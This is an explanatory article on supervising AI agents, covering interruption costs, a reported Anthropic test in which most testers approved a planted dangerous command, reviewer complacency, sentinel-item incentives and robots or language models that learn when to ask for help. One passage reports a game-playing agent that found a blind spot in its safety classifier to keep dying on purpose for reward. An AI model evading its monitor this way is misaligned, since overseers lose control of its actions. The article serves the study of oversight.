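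Students needed about 19 seconds to understand what an assistant had done when it stepped in, compared with 34.5 seconds for the one that only replied. But programs took just under 17 minutes each on average, with no significant difference between versions. Students also felt more disrupted by the assistants that stepped in, especially the version that didn't show where it was working in the code.

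Kuo and colleagues found a similar difference in reading time. Developers responded to suggested code after 45 seconds on average when the assistant started the conversation, and after 101 seconds when they started it themselves. This comparison favors conversations the assistant started, because it counts only the offers that developers chose to open, and the problems developers raised themselves may have been harder. Two-thirds of the developers thought the suggestions helped them finish faster, but the study had no comparison group without them. Only 27% rated the suggestions as reliable.

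A person supervising an agent may be waiting for it, with no other work to interrupt. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) observed 16 technology workers making videos or small web applications with agents. A typical wait lasted a little over a minute. With the ordinary interface, participants spent 35% of their waiting time in other browser tabs. When they also had a side chat about the task, that share fell to 13%. They felt less distracted, but their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale.

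Six participants described a second interruption, when the agent stalled or needed input and they had to leave whatever they had turned to. One complained of "constantly checking" on the agent. So the possibility of a question can take up a supervisor's attention even if the agent never asks one. A reliable alert should reduce this burden, because the supervisor doesn't need to keep checking.

### A range for the cost of one query

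These studies didn't measure how long a supervisor needs to get back to other work after answering an agent's question. The office studies mostly recorded interruptions that had little to do with the task at hand. An agent's question may disrupt a supervisor less than those did if it concerns something the supervisor is already thinking about, or more if the supervisor handed the task to the agent hours ago and first has to remember what it was.

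A rough estimate can still combine the measured parts. People took between 19 and 101 seconds to make sense of an assistant's message or respond to it. The programmers' editing times give a conservative estimate of how long it takes to return to other work. Over a third of those who continued in the same block of code started editing within a minute, and the median was between one and five minutes. The median for those who looked at other code first was between five and 15 minutes.

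| Situation | Reading and answering | Returning to other work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the code at hand, during a pause | 0.5–1 minute | Up to 1 minute | 0.5–2 minutes |
| Question in the middle of ordinary work | 1–2 minutes | 1–5 minutes | 2–7 minutes |
| Question about another task, during difficult work | 2 minutes | 5–15 minutes | 7–17 minutes |

Two to seven minutes is a defensible range for an ordinary query. It is more likely to be too high than too low, because the editing times followed much longer breaks. For the hardest work, even 17 minutes may be too low. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* cites recovery times of 30 to 60 minutes for work on software architecture and security, though these figures may also include time people spent thinking about the next step.

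The range doesn't include stress or mistakes. If interruptions caused as many extra mistakes as in the UNRAVEL task, and each mistake wasted an hour, the mistakes would add 1.4 to 2.4 minutes per query. Most of the range comes from returning to the interrupted task, which supports Wang and colleagues' decision to count the notification separately from the answer.

In the earlier example with 200 decisions a day, each query took up eight minutes, slightly above the range for an ordinary query. With 20 queries a day, asking would take a total of 220 minutes at two minutes per query and 320 at seven, including the time taken by missed errors. At 17 minutes per query, the total would be 520, the same as for full review. The choice between the two methods can therefore depend on when and how a new agent asks.

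This matters much less once the agent has learned to ask only four questions a day and would get only two decisions wrong. Each question may take more of the supervisor's time than before, because the remaining cases are unusual and the supervisor no longer follows the agent's work closely. But each would have to take 97 minutes before asking took as long as full review.

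## Experiments on people who must check everything

A query points the supervisor to a decision that may need attention, but a supervisor who reviews every output has to find the errors unaided. Experiments suggest that people are bad at finding errors when errors are rare.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a direct test of approval prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment created for the study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

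Anthropic reports that only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The classifier behind Anthropic's auto mode, an AI model that reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

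People stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. A person checking after the classifier would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The earlier formula for combining queries with full review assumed that a reviewer does equally well on the errors that remain, which was far from true here.

Testers also did worse later in a session. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Since each tester saw only one dangerous command, these figures compare different people. Testers who click through prompts quickly may reach the 50th sooner, so the decline may partly reflect who got that far rather than fatigue.

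At a catch rate of 13.6%, the imaginary developer who approves 200 actions a day would stop one or two of the day's ten errors. Once the agent learns to make only two errors a day, the developer would stop about one every four days. At a catch rate of 5%, the developer would then stop one every ten days, after 2,000 prompts and more than eight hours of clicking.

The experiment was artificial in ways that could have affected the result in either direction. Testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own files. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while many real mistakes, such as deleting files in the wrong folder, look harmless.

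Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result in the announcement that made the product the default. The announcement doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this experiment. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% alone doesn't show how useful this one is. The result for people is harder to dismiss. With so many testers, chance could have shifted it by only about two percentage points either way. Even if real developers were three times as attentive as the testers, they would stop 41% of harmful commands, well below the 70% that full review needed in the earlier example to have any chance of doing better than asking.

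### Why people miss rare errors

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who search images for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage. Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Targets are rarer still in breast cancer screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

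Older research on vigilance also found that people overlook rare signals, but those signals appeared only briefly. People also miss rare targets in X-rays, which, like approval prompts, stay on the screen until the person has decided.

Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers. The paper also describes three possible causes: people may give up searching sooner, demand stronger evidence before they call something a target, or direct their eyes less toward things that resemble a target. A developer who reads only the first word of a command before clicking "allow" is also giving up the search early.

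Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missing rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. These included a second searcher and forced slower responses, but only one of the seven helped. Chen and Howe (2016) describe it in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. People searched 1,000 images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target. At intervals they got a burst of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and during these bursts they were told after each answer whether it was right. They then missed rare targets no more often than frequent ones, but they also raised more false alarms.

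The second searcher didn't help much because people tend to miss the same targets. Teams that want two developers to approve each change may have the same problem.

Rarity probably explains only part of Anthropic's result, because the testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, while Wolfe's participants missed 30% of the rarest targets. Wolfe's participants were only searching, and they knew what they were looking for. The testers were trying to get coding work done and nobody had told them to expect a dangerous command, which made their situation closer to that of a developer at work.

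### Recruiters with a more reliable assistant

As an AI system makes fewer errors, its users may trust it more. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested how this affects their work. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, solely on the applicants' math ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's math skills, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

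Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter one of three AI assistants or none, and told them how accurate their assistant was. They judged four applications alone and eight with the assistant, learning each time whether they were right. The results come from the next 32 applications.

| Assistant | Accuracy of the assistant alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
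| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| "Bad" | About 75% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| "Good" | About 85% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Nearly perfect | Over 99% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

This experiment is weak evidence that a better assistant can lead to worse decisions, though people often cite it as proof. The difference between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be chance. On a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, those with the bad assistant did better by a borderline significant margin.

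The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the bad assistant spent over 11 seconds more on each application than those with the good one. But recruiters with the good assistant took about as long as those with none, so "falling asleep" is an exaggeration. It would be more accurate to say that people looked harder when they knew their assistant was unreliable.

Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the good assistant would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. They were right 74% of the time, so in every 100 applications they introduced about 11 more errors than they corrected. Even recruiters with the nearly perfect assistant overruled it often enough that they were right only 85% of the time. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy between the groups with the good and bad assistants would replicate,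 partly because the groups also read slightly different descriptions of their assistants. He is more confident about the difference in time.

Fact-checkers made a similar mistake in an experiment that a researcher described to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse with its help than the AI would have done alone, so they must have overruled it too often.

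The catch rate counts only the errors that a reviewer stops, so it leaves out the harm a reviewer can do by "correcting" good work. As an agent improves, there is more good work to spoil. The danger is smaller for matters of preference, where the supervisor usually decides what is right.

### Managers and an "AI employee"

People might also check work differently depending on who or what they believe produced it. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave managers in human resources and finance 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. They told some managers that an AI tool had drafted the documents, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had. The documents were the same for all three groups.

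The label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes among the 813 managers analyzed. But the researchers found differences among managers whose organizations already listed AI agents on their organizational or workflow charts. Such managers made up 23% of the managers in an earlier survey from which the participants came.

| Managers with AI agents on the chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
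|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the review (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.44 | About 0.37 |
| Asked for an additional review | 50% | About 72% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | About 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI system | 19% | About 27% |

The accuracy score, known as F1, combines the share of errors that a manager found with the share of the manager's objections that were correct. The score fell by 0.07, or about 16%. Managers seem to have checked less carefully when they could regard the AI as responsible, although it can't be disciplined or lose its job. The human label didn't have the same effect.

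This result needs confirmation. If the share in the experiment was also 23%, only about 60 managers in each group came from such organizations. According to the study's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the researchers balanced the groups by field, by how often managers reviewed others' work and by how often they used AI, but not by whether AI agents were on the chart. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) nevertheless reports that managers found 18% fewer errors, without mentioning that the effect appeared only in a subgroup. The slightly higher figure may come from a July version of the paper, which HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* refers to.

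The scores in the full sample may matter more than the effect of the label. Managers who thought they were checking an AI tool's work averaged 0.48, even though they had experience with such documents. Every document contained errors, so they didn't miss them because errors were rare. But they had only four minutes per document if they wanted to finish all five.

### Why paying for accuracy becomes expensive

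In the model by Huang and colleagues, workers rationally check less as errors become rarer, so review can be poor without any lapse of attention. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, whose work Knowledge at Wharton summarizes, conclude that employers must pay more for careful oversight as the AI becomes more reliable, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

A simple version shows why. Suppose the AI gets an item wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs them e²/2 and catches an error with probability e. The final result is then correct with probability 1 − p + pe. If the employer pays R for each correct item, the reviewer's expected gain is

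R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2.

More effort raises the expected payment at a rate of Rp and the cost of effort at a rate of e, so the reviewer does best by choosing e = Rp, as long as Rp is no more than 1.

| AI error rate | Payment per correct item needed for an effort of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10 |
| 1% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 500 |

The effort costs the reviewer only 0.125 per item. At an error rate of 1%, the employer pays almost 400 times as much, because a reviewer who read nothing would still be paid for 99% of the items.

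The problem arises only if payments can't be negative. A fine of 50 for each missed error would create the same incentive, and the fines would average only 0.25 per item. But at an error rate of 0.1%, the fine would have to be 500. Few people would accept a job in which one oversight could lose them 4,000 times the pay that would compensate them for their effort on an item.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any rule that pays only for observed accuracy, not just a fixed payment per item, the expected payment must grow without limit as the error rate approaches zero. For more complicated rules, however, the paper's lower limit on the payment rises much more slowly. It increases by half when the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, whereas a fixed payment per item must increase tenfold.

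Their proof also concerns a single rule that has to work at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can do better. If the rate is 1%, a bonus of about 82 for each flawless batch of 100 items also leads to an effort of 0.5. The reviewer earns it about 61% of the time, so it averages 0.5 per item instead of 50. This assumes the reviewer chooses one level of effort for the whole batch. The employer would also have to know whether all 100 items were correct, which could take a second full review.

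### Sentinel items with a bonus

Yin and colleagues avoid this difficulty by rewarding reviewers for finding errors that the employer has planted. Suppose a share ρ of the items are sentinel items, and the reviewer receives a bonus b for correcting one. In the simple model, the reviewer's best effort is then

e = ρb.

With 5% sentinel items and a bonus of 10, the effort is 0.5. The AI's own error rate doesn't appear in the formula, so the reviewer works just as hard if real errors become ten times rarer. The bonuses average 0.25 per item, because one item in 20 is a sentinel and the reviewer corrects half of the sentinels. The employer must also pay to make the sentinel items.

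For the developer with 200 decisions a day, this would mean about ten sentinel items. At first, they would double the number of errors to find. Once the agent has learned enough to make only two errors a day, five in every six errors would be planted. Sentinel items keep the catch rate from falling, but the developer would still have to read everything.

Yin and colleagues tested their method only with simulated reviewers, who either behaved as the model predicts or put in a fixed fraction of the predicted effort. Real people respond to more than payment. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them, but a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward. Sentinel items could help in both ways, because they make errors more frequent and more rewarding to find.

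The evidence for the effect of frequency is better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among similar shapes, and 10% of the displays contained one. For half the students, the researchers spread 50 extra displays with a T through the task and pointed out the letter afterwards. The others got a block of 50 extra displays, half of them with a T. Both groups then found more of the real targets, with hardly any more false alarms. A later experiment suggested that the feedback mattered less than the impression that targets were common.

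Many countries already require airports to use a similar system, which projects images of fictitious weapons or explosives into the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was fake, and those who miss too many have to take more training. Becker and colleagues note that the system has mainly been used to train and monitor screeners, but their results suggest that it may also help screeners find real threats.

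Chen and Howe found a less favorable result in a laboratory version of cancer screening. They planted enough extra targets to raise the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People probably found more of the real targets but probably also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that planting targets helped people separate targets from harmless shapes better than having two people check each image, and they advised against a clinical trial.

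The planted targets also increased the time people took to decide that an image contained no target, from 13.5 to 22.8 seconds. An employer who uses sentinel items to make reviewers more careful should therefore expect to pay for more of their time.

### Can reviewers recognize planted errors?

If reviewers can tell at a glance which errors are planted, they can collect the bonus and ignore everything else. In Yin and colleagues' model, the effort reviewers put into an ordinary item depends on how likely they think it is to be a planted error, or sentinel. If the true share of sentinels is 5% but reviewers think an ordinary item has only a 4% chance of being one, effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If they are certain it isn't a sentinel, effort falls to zero.

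It's fine for reviewers to know that their employer plants errors, as long as they can't tell which errors are planted. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets and their purpose, because nobody could deceive professional radiologists about this for long. The planted targets looked exactly like the real ones, and participants still changed how they searched.

Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make convincing sentinel items. An employer can alter correct outputs, which is easy to do on a large scale but may produce errors unlike the AI's own. The employer can also reuse real AI mistakes that somebody later corrected, which are harder to recognize as sentinels, but there may not be enough of them.

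The second method is less reliable when the agent learns, because its old mistakes are the ones it has learned to avoid and may not resemble the mistakes it still makes. This matters because planted errors draw attention to similar errors. When Becker and colleagues asked people to look for both a T and an O, planting mostly one letter helped people find that letter much more than the other. Planted deletion commands might therefore make a developer better at noticing dangerous deletions, but not at noticing that a sales report uses the wrong time zone.

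Yin and colleagues argue that a planted error doesn't have to look exactly like a real one if finding it takes the same careful reading. A proofreader has to read the whole text to find a planted factual error, and correcting it takes little effort. This argument works less well for approval prompts, where a command to erase a whole disk may stand out without careful reading. Planted commands also have to be harmless if somebody approves them, which Anthropic ensured by changing only the text of the prompt.

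### How long review takes

Studies of review seldom measure how long it takes in ordinary work. Confluence (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 workers by Glean, a company that sells workplace AI software. The workers estimated that they spent 6.4 hours a week making AI output usable, which included checking and correcting it but also giving the same background information to several tools.

Such estimates can be badly wrong. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Afterwards, they thought it had made them about 20% faster, but they had actually taken 19% longer with AI.

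METR also analyzed screen recordings and found that when the developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and correcting its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so much of that time went to code they didn't keep.

Those developers used AI tools from early 2025. In a later experiment, which METR described in February 2026, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no gain. Many developers had also kept tasks they didn't want to do without AI out of the experiment, so METR thought the true gain was probably larger. The overall times don't show how much of the work was review. An agent can save its user time even if reviewing its work takes longer than before, because the agent may do much more of the writing.

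### When review works better

Giving people fewer things to check should help, but it isn't enough. Testers in Anthropic's experiment were about three times as likely to stop a dangerous command early in a session as after 50 prompts, yet even early on they approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

People also need enough time for each item and a reason to use that time. Forced delays did little in the visual search experiments, while the recruiters with the bad assistant took longer because they expected it to make mistakes. In real use, people reject plans from Anthropic's coding agent far more often than single actions. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may more often contain something they dislike.

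Reviewers can use their time better if they know where an AI system is likely to fail. Knowledge at Wharton therefore recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others over systems whose rare errors could be anywhere. A developer who knows that an agent handles file names well but often misunderstands discounts can skip the file names and study the discounts.

Suppose the agent makes two errors in 200 decisions, and the developer has 200 minutes for review. Reviewing every decision allows one minute for each, and 1% of them are wrong. If the developer can pick out 20 decisions that include both errors, each gets ten minutes, and 10% of them are wrong, which is still a low share compared with visual search experiments. This depends on picking the right 20, and the developer still has to sample the other 180 for mistakes the agent made with confidence.

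## Experiments with systems that learn when to ask

A supervisor who reviews everything a system does leaves a record of what they object to. If the system can learn from that record, a short period of full review might make later review unnecessary. Researchers tested this idea on video games in 2017, and those who later worked on robots and language models have mostly tried to reduce the human time it takes.

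### Four hours of full review

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) supervised systems learning to play three Atari games by trial and error. A researcher watched every frame for about four hours, with the game slowed down. When a move was about to cause a "catastrophe", the researcher blocked it and substituted a safe one, and the system received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier to imitate these decisions, and it did the blocking for another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

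| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Catastrophes with the classifier in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | One per 10,000 frames, down from one per 200 without oversight |

Without oversight, the systems caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The researchers had chosen catastrophes that a player could avert at the last moment, and those in Pong and Space Invaders were also easy to recognize. The Pong classifier even stopped a system that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

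For comparison, the researchers stopped blocking catastrophic actions after the first hours and only penalized them. The systems never stopped causing catastrophes. Even a system that had mastered Pong attempted a forbidden move about once every 80 games. It stopped only when the researchers turned off learning and made it always choose its preferred move. The researchers concluded that the system kept forgetting how bad those moves were and having to relearn it. An agent that continues to learn may likewise lose a preference it had learned correctly, so a good record doesn't justify ending all checks.

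An early version of the Road Runner classifier failed in a different way. It worked well for 16 million frames, but then deaths rose almost to the rate without oversight. By dying at the right moment, the system could replay the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. The classifier blocked its usual way of doing this, but the system eventually learned to wait for the coyote in the top right corner of the screen. That position looked different from the others, and the classifier presumably didn't recognize the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the classifier's 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which reduced deaths from one per 500 frames to the one per 10,000 in the table.

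This was distribution shift caused by the system under review. Its training rewarded it for any gap it found in the classifier, so four hours of examples from a beginner's play couldn't cover everything it would try later.

### Why a safer system is harder to learn from

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time their method needs with a simple formula:

human time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

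In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, there was one catastrophe in every 166 observations, and the classifier needed 120 examples. Multiplying these gives about 4.4 hours of the person's time.

Once the system had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples from it would take a human supervisor about 110 days without a break, or more than 330 eight-hour working days. The extra time would not improve the classifier, because the supervisor would spend it watching safe play.

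The same thing happens to the imaginary developer whose agent makes 200 decisions a day. Suppose the developer wants 120 examples of errors to train an automatic reviewer, and reads one decision a minute. If the agent makes ten errors a day, this takes 2,400 decisions, or 40 hours of reading. If it makes two errors a day, this takes 12,000 decisions, or 200 hours, even if the developer misses nothing. Collecting examples is therefore much quicker while the agent still makes many errors, but those examples show the kinds of mistakes it makes early on.

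Saunders and colleagues suggested letting a system seek out catastrophes early, for instance in a simulation, so that examples accumulate faster. They also suggested calling the person only when the system comes close to danger or enters an unfamiliar situation. This would spare the person most of the watching, but the system would have to recognize every new danger or unfamiliar situation itself, because nobody would be watching the rest of the time.

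### Robots that ask when a situation is new or risky

In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) trained a network to steer a simulated racing car by imitating a supervisor. In DAgger, an older method, the network drives and the supervisor supplies the right action for every moment. Their version, SafeDAgger, adds a second network that predicts whether the first network's steering would differ from the supervisor's by more than a fixed amount. If so, the supervisor takes over, and the first network trains on those moments.

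At first, the supervisor drove 7.1% of the time on an empty track and 10.8% in traffic. These shares fell over later rounds of training, but much more slowly when the car trained on the same number of randomly chosen moments. The car therefore learned more from help with hard cases than from help with random ones. The supervisor was a program that knew the positions of all the cars, so the experiment doesn't measure how much effort supervising would take a person.

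A robot doesn't need to ask for help every time it would act differently from its supervisor. Its arm can take another path through empty space without harm, but a small deviation while it grips something may ruin the task. ThriftyDAgger (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore asks for help if a situation is either novel or risky. It measures novelty by training several copies of the robot's control program on different samples of the supervisor's demonstrations and checking how much they disagree. It measures risk by estimating the probability that the robot will fail to complete the task from its current position. A familiar step, such as threading a ring over a peg, can still be risky. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that the method depends on the accuracy of both estimates.

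The supervisor sets a budget, such as requests on 1% of time steps. ThriftyDAgger then ranks all earlier situations by novelty and by risk, and requests help when a new one ranks in the top 1% on either measure. In a simulated task with the ring and peg, novelty led to requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on another 0.79%, so the total was almost twice the budget.

After training, the ThriftyDAgger robot threaded the ring on its own in 73 of 100 attempts. A robot trained with SafeDAgger succeeded in 24, and another succeeded in 57 after training with a supervisor who watched constantly and decided when to step in. When the ThriftyDAgger robot could still ask for help, it succeeded in all 20 attempts.

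However, ThriftyDAgger kept the supervisor busy for longer each time. Hoque and colleagues calculate the supervisor's burden by adding the effort of switching, expressed in steps, to the average length of an intervention, then multiplying the sum by the number of interventions. During training, ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 interventions and 43.6 steps of human control per attempt, compared with 3.89 and 19.8 for SafeDAgger. ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden than SafeDAgger if each switch counts for more than about eight steps. LazyDAgger, an improved SafeDAgger with fewer and longer interventions, needed 1.46 interventions and 13.2 steps. ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden than LazyDAgger only if each switch counts for more than about 52 steps. Asking rarely but at length is therefore worthwhile mainly when interruptions are very disruptive.

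### Asking compared with constant watching

Hoque and colleagues also compared having robots ask for help with having people watch them constantly. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots. In one arrangement, the robots asked for help, and people could play a card-matching game between requests. In the other, people had to watch all three robots and decide when to step in, which left no time for the game.

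| Arrangement | Interventions | Tasks the robots completed | Pairs of cards found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant watching | 10.6 | 5.1 | – |
| Requests by SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| Requests by LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| Requests by ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed almost twice as many tasks as under constant watching (9.2 versus 5.1), and people also got other work done. With SafeDAgger, the robots asked more than twice as often as with ThriftyDAgger and completed fewer tasks than under constant watching. So a system that asks can be better or worse than constant watching, depending on how well it chooses when to ask. Only ten people took part, but the difference between ThriftyDAgger and constant watching is large compared with the variation between participants.

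A robot can also ask for help that would make no difference. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used 134 simulated missions to train a robot to request help when it was unlikely to make progress alone and help was likely to be useful. Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking objects it had detected. Each person had three ten-minute sessions.

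| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored (square meters) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Perceived workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The fixed rule sent an alert when the robot had hardly moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10. The learned requests reduced alerts by more than a third, while the robot explored 14% more ground. People found the work hardest without any alerts, when they had to notice every problem themselves. The robot didn't learn during the sessions, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could adapt to a particular supervisor.

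### Whether requests fall as the robot improves

The drawback of a fixed budget is that a robot that asks about the least familiar 1% of situations tends to keep asking about them however good it becomes. ThriftyDAgger had mixed results. When a surgical robot learned to route a cable around four pegs, interventions fell from 1.42 per successful attempt during training to 0.40 afterwards, and steps of human control fell from 15.2 to 1.5. In the ring task, human control fell by half, but interventions rose from 0.88 to 1.35.

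Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, tied requests more directly to the robot's progress. Their method, AIM, learns to score how likely the supervisor is to step in. For each recorded situation, it compares what the robot would do now with what the supervisor did. The score is high where the two actions differ and falls as the robot comes to act like the supervisor. At the start, a supervisor must watch the first two runs in full.

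| Task | Method | Share of steps under expert control | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | ThriftyDAgger | 21% | 58% |
| Simulated driving | AIM | 24% | 82% |
| Finding a way through rooms | ThriftyDAgger | 27% | 42% |
| Finding a way through rooms | AIM | 9% | 63% |

In the second task, AIM needed far less help and learned more. In driving, it asked for help less than ThriftyDAgger during the first 4,000 steps, but over all of training the expert was in control for a slightly larger share of the time with AIM. AIM's advantage in driving came from asking at more useful moments. On a simple test road, Cai and colleagues found that AIM asked only near traffic cones and a roadblock, while ThriftyDAgger asked along the whole stretch of obstacles. Trained networks served as the expert in all these tests and, unlike human supervisors, never got tired or lost their place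 in other work.

### Language models that ask too often or too rarely

A language-model agent has to decide what to ask as well as when, while a robot can hand over control without explaining what it needs.

Models differ widely in how often they ask. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three models 100 sessions each on simulated office tasks with some information missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, but the 52% rate doesn't show that it asked too much, because every task had a gap, although some of the gaps were harmless. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 3% of its sessions, against 11% for Claude, but that difference may partly reflect how well each model does the work itself.

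It is easier to show that a system asks too rarely, because researchers can add the missing information and see whether results improve. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) removed details from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, and let agents ask for them. A single agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 61.2% of the problems. When one agent looked for gaps in the instructions and another wrote the code, the pair solved 69.4%, much closer to the result with complete instructions. The pair also asked less on simple problems than on complex ones. An agent that is also writing code may overlook gaps that an agent assigned only to look for them would notice.

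*CONTRA* (2026) reports that Edwards and Schuster's method often misses necessary questions. It proposes a method that first searches broadly for possible questions, then discards those whose answers wouldn't change the program. In its developers' own tests, with a limit of five questions, this method struck the best balance between finding necessary questions and avoiding needless ones for each of four coding agents.

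Training can also make models ask more. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) describes a model trained on programming problems with missing or contradictory details. In tests that called for clarification, it asked 64% of the time and asked a good question 52% of the time, more than twice the rate of the comparison models. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* proposes rewarding questions that reduce an agent's uncertainty about what the user wants, rather than those that merely sound fluent or polite. But an answer that reduces uncertainty is still useless if the agent would have done the same thing without it.

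### Asking about the wrong thing

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures this directly with Ask2Decide, a test made up of 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent receives a request and incomplete records, while an "operator" knows several more facts about the day. Software calculates exactly which of these facts can change the best plan.

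Many of the important facts are paired with another that sounds just as important but makes no difference. In one task, an agent plans rides for two vehicles. The first has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan, and the second has to be back by 10:40, which it would be anyway. An agent that thinks about its plan should ask about the first vehicle, while one that asks at random is equally likely to ask about either.

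The table shows the results for four models. A loss of 0 means the plan was the best possible, and a loss of 1 means it was impossible to carry out or at least twice as far from the target as it should have been.

 If the aim is the shortest total distance, for example, a plan with twice the necessary distance has a loss of 1.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans that nobody could carry out | Loss of the first plan | Loss if told every fact at the start | Loss after up to two revisions |
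|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

All four models planned far better when they had the facts, so most of the loss came from facts they failed to find out. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything. The other three learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins, a slight preference for useful facts that disappeared on the larger tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task on the larger tasks and still learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

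Asking more questions would therefore not have solved the problem. An agent that asks too often or too rarely can adjust its threshold for asking, but no threshold helps an agent that can't tell which facts would change its plan.

The share of important facts that an agent learns is roughly comparable to coverage. In the earlier example with the slower reviewer, coverage was 70%, and full review was better only if a missed error lost more than 240 minutes. If coverage is 45% and the reviewer still catches 80% of errors, that threshold drops to about 69 minutes. Asking would still be better if the reviewer were as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who stopped only 14% of dangerous commands.

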